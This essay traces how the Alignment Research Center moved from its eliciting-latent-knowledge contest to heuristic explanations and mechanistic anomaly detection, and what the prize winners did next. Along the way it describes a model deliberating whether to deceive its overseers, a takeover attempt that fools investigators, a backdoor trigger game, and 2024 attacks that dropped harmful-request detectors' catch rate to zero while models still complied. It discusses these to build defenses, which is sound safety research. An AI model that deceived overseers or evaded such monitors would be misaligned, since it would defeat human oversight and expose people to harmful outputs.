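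This answers the objection about brute facts better than ARC could in 2025, but, as the writer admitted, it commits ARC to explaining far more. So far there is little evidence that ARC can. In another discussion in 2026, ARC's side said that it couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Its test cases include networks with at most a few hundred parameters that find, for example, the second-largest number in a list.

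### What ARC now says about ELK

Christiano, who had been advising governments and AI developers, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the plan as finding explanations of why powerful networks behave as they do in training, using them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and training against those predictions. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that one can be found without much more difficulty than training the network.

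Christiano puts ARC's overall chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 percent, counting only success that comes before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Xu's estimate of one in three was for solving ELK and had no such deadline, so the two aren't directly comparable. Christiano also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

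Neither his post nor Winer's presents ELK as ARC's immediate problem. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection, once ARC's route to ELK, as an optional part of the plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. He wrote that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

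In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader asked what would ensure that ARC's explanations and training objectives kept their intended meaning. Someone replying for ARC said that it is starting with computations, where every question has a precise meaning, and will then move to events that people can observe. After that, it hopes to define a diamond as whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations. The replier had some thoughts about why this should work but called them "far from a complete story". The reader then asked how one would know that a mechanism labeled "diamond" responded to real diamonds and not to pictures of them, but nobody answered in the thread.

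Elsewhere in the comments, ARC considered an AI system that might try to take over. An estimator could predict how likely people would be to find something badly wrong if they investigated, and that probability should jump when the system tried. This wouldn't help if the takeover would fool the investigators. In that case, ARC said it would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

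## Did entrants follow the center to heuristic explanations?

Most entrants did not follow ARC to heuristic explanations, as far as author lists, staff pages and public comments show. Jacob Hilton joined ARC's theory team within a year and a half of winning his prize and later ran the organization. Two other winners, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma, read the new plan closely and criticized it. Nate Thomas helped build a benchmark that suits the plan. The other researchers who tested mechanistic anomaly detection outside ARC are not on the list of winners.

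### Hilton's route to ARC

Hilton worked at OpenAI when the contest opened, and was already working on honesty in models before he won a prize. *Jacob Hilton*, a MATS profile, lists a background in pure mathematics, a doctorate in set theory, and work at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. He had led WebGPT, a project to train a model to answer questions with citations from the web, and later wrote that he had wanted to explore truthfulness and the oversight of capable models. On January 17, 2022, three days after ARC's first batch of entries closed, he published an essay that treated truthful language models as a warm-up for aligning more general AI.

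Jacob Hilton didn't change jobs at once. His LessWrong posts from the rest of 2022 are mostly about OpenAI's work and related subjects. One in October presented a paper on what goes wrong when a model optimizes too hard for a reward model's score. A later remark of his suggests he left OpenAI around the start of 2023 or earlier. In June 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* listed him as one of three permanent members of the theory team, with Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

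Hilton wrote much of ARC's public explanation of its new program, including the 2024 posts on surprise accounting and on how ARC's projects fit together. He and Gabriel Wu also ran the first experiments on rare outputs. With Christiano, Xu and Victor Lecomte, he worked on *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which formalizes backdoor defense, an interest of ARC's, as a game. An attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and leaves the function almost unchanged everywhere else. A defender receives the altered function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

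The four researchers proved that an efficient defense exists whenever an algorithm can efficiently learn the original kind of function from examples. For general circuits, though, no efficient defense works if programs can be scrambled as thoroughly as ARC assumed when it rejected some contest entries.

Hilton became executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then stayed as vice president of research when Christiano took over as executive director in 2026. ARC's staff page now lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Of the five, only Hilton won a prize in 2022.

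The contest may have contributed to Hilton's hiring, since ARC ran it partly to find people to hire and had read two of his proposals, but neither the hiring notice nor his profile mentions it. He and Christiano also had a connection outside the contest, as both had worked at OpenAI, Christiano before founding ARC. Hilton's contest entry proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter can use, and none of his later projects at ARC develops that idea.

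ARC's other collaborators during this period do not appear on the contest's 2022 list of winners. Christiano wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence with two colleagues, and none of the three won a prize in the contest. ARC credits one later project to several researchers, visitors and collaborators, including Zihao Chen, George Robinson, David Matolcsi, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar, and none of them is on the list. Holly Mandel, who shared one of Hilton's prizes, is not on it either. Some of these people may still have entered the contest without appearing on the list.

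Beth Barnes joined ARC in 2022, but to start its evaluations team, which worked separately from the theorists. If she counts, ARC recruited at least two of its prize winners. That is a small share of the winners, but a lot for an organization that had two researchers when the contest began.

### Kumar and Varma play the breaker

In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a plan in a post about mechanistic anomaly detection. Kumar and Varma, who had won their prize with Victoria Krakovna, looked for ways it could fail in the comments, as ARC had done with entrants' proposals during the contest.

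Kumar first objected that the explanation would describe the predictor's circuits rather than the diamond. A person would say that the diamond appears on camera because it is there and the cameras work. ARC's algorithm would instead find an explanation, π, of which activations produce the forecast. Both explanations hold on the training data. But the predictor's notion of "the same object" might differ subtly from a person's, so π could still explain the forecast in a case where the diamond is gone.

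Christiano replied that he was willing to assume the predictor was arbitrarily strange. He said the algorithm wouldn't rely on π as a whole, since any part of π that explained the training data but not the new forecast would be enough to raise the alarm. He didn't think Kumar's case could happen, and asked him what was physically happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed.

Varma offered two more concrete cases. In one, the model reasons about whether to deceive people, perhaps because it has read ARC's post about catching deceptive models. This reasoning affects its behavior in training, so it is already part of π, and a later lie would come from the same reasoning. Christiano had an answer to that:

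1. In training, the model asks itself whether to tell the truth and always concludes that it should.
2. One can therefore replace the outcome of that deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still explain everything the model did in training.
3. When the model later decides to lie, the simplified explanation predicts the truth. It doesn't account for the lie, so the detector flags it.

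In Varma's other case, the predictor has an alien idea of what it means for an object to persist, and a very capable robber exploits the difference between this idea and ours. Christiano again asked what the idea was and how the model would implement it. He said the example could use made-up physics, but nobody in the thread supplied a worked-out case. Christiano thought it very plausible that no counterexample existed because the algorithm would work.

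Kumar then objected more broadly that the approach was "unfalsifiable", though he labeled this claim as bold and not very confident. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still covers its forecast. But if the predictor knows this, the usual explanation by definition no longer applies. ARC seemed to him to have defined knowledge in terms of explanations and then declared the problem solved.

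Christiano disagreed. He said the plan would fail if ARC couldn't define explanations, find them, or check them against new inputs without constant false alarms. Researchers could also look for a model that intuitively distinguishes two mechanisms when no heuristic argument does. If ARC had a working method, they could test it on backdoors and tampered sensors. Christiano compared Kumar's objection to complaining that the third step of a plan is hard to judge before anyone knows how the first step went.

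That answers the charge of unfalsifiability in principle, but it is also an admission of what made the new program hard for outsiders to join. The contest's proposals were definite enough that someone could break them in an afternoon, but ARC's proposal contained an undefined term, "explanation", so neither the builder nor the breaker could establish whether a case defeated it.

Neither Kumar nor Varma said why he didn't work on heuristic explanations. Kumar wrote that he was unclear on what progress ARC had made, which is the closest any winner came to giving a reason. Varma's next paper on eliciting latent knowledge was the 2023 criticism of contrast-consistent search.

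In the same thread, Christiano said that ARC had begun with simple options that required no new philosophy or machinery, but had by then "given up on the easy outs". Most of the contest's winning strategies were easy outs in this sense, since they relied on a regularizer.

### Anomaly detectors outside ARC

Researchers elsewhere did take up mechanistic anomaly detection. The November post had suggested experiments for them, from backdoors to toy versions of the diamond problem. One toy version uses the Game of Life, with sensors near two opposite corners of the grid. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled from one to the other. The detector then has to flag a case in which two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. Other suggestions used language models. A character in a story may give a wrong answer because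 the model hasn't learned the right one, or because the model predicts that the character would lie, and a detector should distinguish the two cases.

Erik Jenner became the best-known outside advocate. Eight days after ARC's paper appeared, he posted a summary, *ARC paper* (Jenner 2022), in which he noted that he had no part in the work. By 2024 he was helping to organize experiments, which he, Rehnberg and Daniels introduced to other researchers in *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*. That introduction relied less on heuristic arguments than ARC's and drew a closer parallel with interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

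Jenner was also one of Bailey's coauthors on the 2024 attacks against activation detectors. The attacks could often lower the catch rate of detectors trained to recognize harmful requests from 100 percent to zero, while still getting the model to comply about 90 percent of the time. Detectors that looked for unusual activations were vulnerable too.

EleutherAI ran the most direct tests. Its researchers trained "quirky" language models to answer questions correctly in ordinary contexts but make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues reported that an anomaly detector rated a randomly chosen untruthful case as more anomalous than a randomly chosen truthful one 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

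Later results were less encouraging. For *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI's team built detectors on attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating how much each activation matters to an output. If an activation is *a* on one input and *a*′ on another, and *f* is the output, then swapping one for the other changes the output by roughly

(*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*f*/∂*a*.

None of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations, although attribution should help if the reason for an output matters. An unusual activation that has no effect on the output gets an attribution near zero, whereas an activation-only detector would flag it.

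The team did better when it judged whole batches of test cases together, but this is less useful for a vault, whose owner has to decide about one plan at a time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried a large variety of features and scoring rules and similarly found that detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. The paper suggests that such methods might already help where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would need further advances.

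These experiments show that simpler versions of ARC's idea have so far gained little from being mechanistic. They don't refute ARC's plan, because an attribution is a crude substitute for an explanation of the whole network, which nobody can yet produce.

Neither Jenner and his two coauthors nor the EleutherAI researchers on the 2023 paper are on the list of winners. Thomas is the only outside researcher discussed here who is, but the measurement-tampering benchmark Thomas worked on doesn't depend on ARC's theory.

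### A prize for filling in a table

ARC offered money for help with heuristic explanations once in the program's first three years, for two problems it posted in 2023. Both were about matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. They came from a requirement that an estimator never give an impossible answer.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows the difficulty. Take three arrows, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of length 1. Someone has calculated that *a*·*b* = 0.9 and *b*·*c* = 0.9, where the dot product measures how closely two arrows line up, but nobody has calculated *a*·*c*. An estimator that presumes no connection fills in 0. It then estimates the squared length of *a* − *b* + *c* as

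3 − 2(0.9) − 2(0.9) + 2(0) = −0.6,

and no squared length is negative. Any value from 0.62 to 1 for the missing entry would remove the contradiction. With three arrows this is easy, but ARC wanted fast and very precise methods for huge tables with most of the entries missing.

Nobody solved either problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500 each, to Elad Hazan, to Som Bagchi with Jacob Stavrianos, and to Shalev Ben-David. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution. It then weakened its requirement so that an estimator only has to avoid a negative answer when given a proof for that particular case.

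This contest paid out $1,500, about half a percent of what ARC had spent on the ELK contest, and none of it went to a 2022 winner. But Stavrianos later became one of ARC's collaborators, so even a contest this small may have helped ARC find a collaborator.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its first large contest for the new program in 2026. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 for improvements to ARC's algorithms for random networks. ARC and its partner AIcrowd later put $50,000 into the first paid phase and planned at least $100,000 for the second. The first paid phase raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32 because ARC's algorithms get worse with depth.

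Most of the money goes to whoever gets the lowest error. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC also awards $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second to the method that most improves its own understanding. Entrants may use language models freely, and many of the strongest warm-up entries seem to have been written with help from these models.

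When ARC announced the challenge, it wrote that its earlier prizes had been either more educational or less central to its research. This fits the 2022 contest's aim of teaching people about ELK.

### Competing explanations

The new program needed more mathematics. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* says that ARC had more need than in its previous round for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematical and programming puzzles. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* had recommended the 2022 contest because it had few prerequisites and asked entrants only for a move and a counter-move in a game.

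ARC has since looked increasingly to universities for collaborators. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit in 2025 at the invitation of Mike Winer, then a physics postdoc. The visitor knew ARC by its reputation for unusually abstract work. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Winer suggests giving different problems to different academics, such as extending the results to transformers or to Turing machines.

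Still, the mathematics can't have deterred everyone who stayed away. James Payor and Abram Demski have worked on provability logic and the theory of agents, so they could presumably have read ARC's paper without much trouble, but neither seems to have joined the program.

Some capable readers weren't persuaded that the problem was worth their time. The commenter carboniferous_umbraculum wrote that they "haven't been very motivated to engage much with ARC's recent work". They found the paper confusing, noted that it discussed its possible uses in machine learning only in the final appendix, and couldn't see why they should drop other projects for it. ARC's side called this a reasonable view and admitted that its posts didn't yet give a complete picture. The commenter isn't on the list of winners, so this is evidence about ARC's audience and only indirectly about its entrants.

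The lack of an invitation is harder to judge. ARC published research problems in 2022 and advertised jobs in 2023, so anyone who wanted to take part could find a way to do so. But it no longer offered feedback and $5,000 or more for a few days' thought. If the money and attention had drawn people to ELK, most of them had little reason to stay once both ended in early 2022, nine months before the first paper on heuristic arguments.

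By then, entrants also had an alternative to heuristic explanations. ARC's paper came out on November 12, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and the paper on contrast-consistent search followed in December. A researcher interested in latent knowledge could now train a truth probe on an open model in an afternoon. The winners who kept studying the question all ran experiments on trained language models, whereas ARC published no experiments until 2024. The timing is consistent with such experiments drawing winners away from ARC's approach, but no winner has given that as the reason. It also doesn't explain why so few of them tried anomaly detection, which EleutherAI tested on the same sort of models.

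Many winners already had jobs, several at AI companies with their own safety teams. Hilton also had a job and left it. ARC's size may matter as much as the winners' circumstances. In June 2023 it had three permanent theorists and at most three temporary ones, so it could have taken on only a few winners even if ten had wanted to work there.

ARC could use its private records to distinguish between some of these explanations. It knows who submitted the 197 proposals and who applied for its research jobs in 2022 and 2023. If many entrants applied and ARC turned them down, they were interested, but ARC had too few openings or wanted different skills. If almost none applied, ARC would have to ask them whether they had read the 2022 paper and what they were doing instead.
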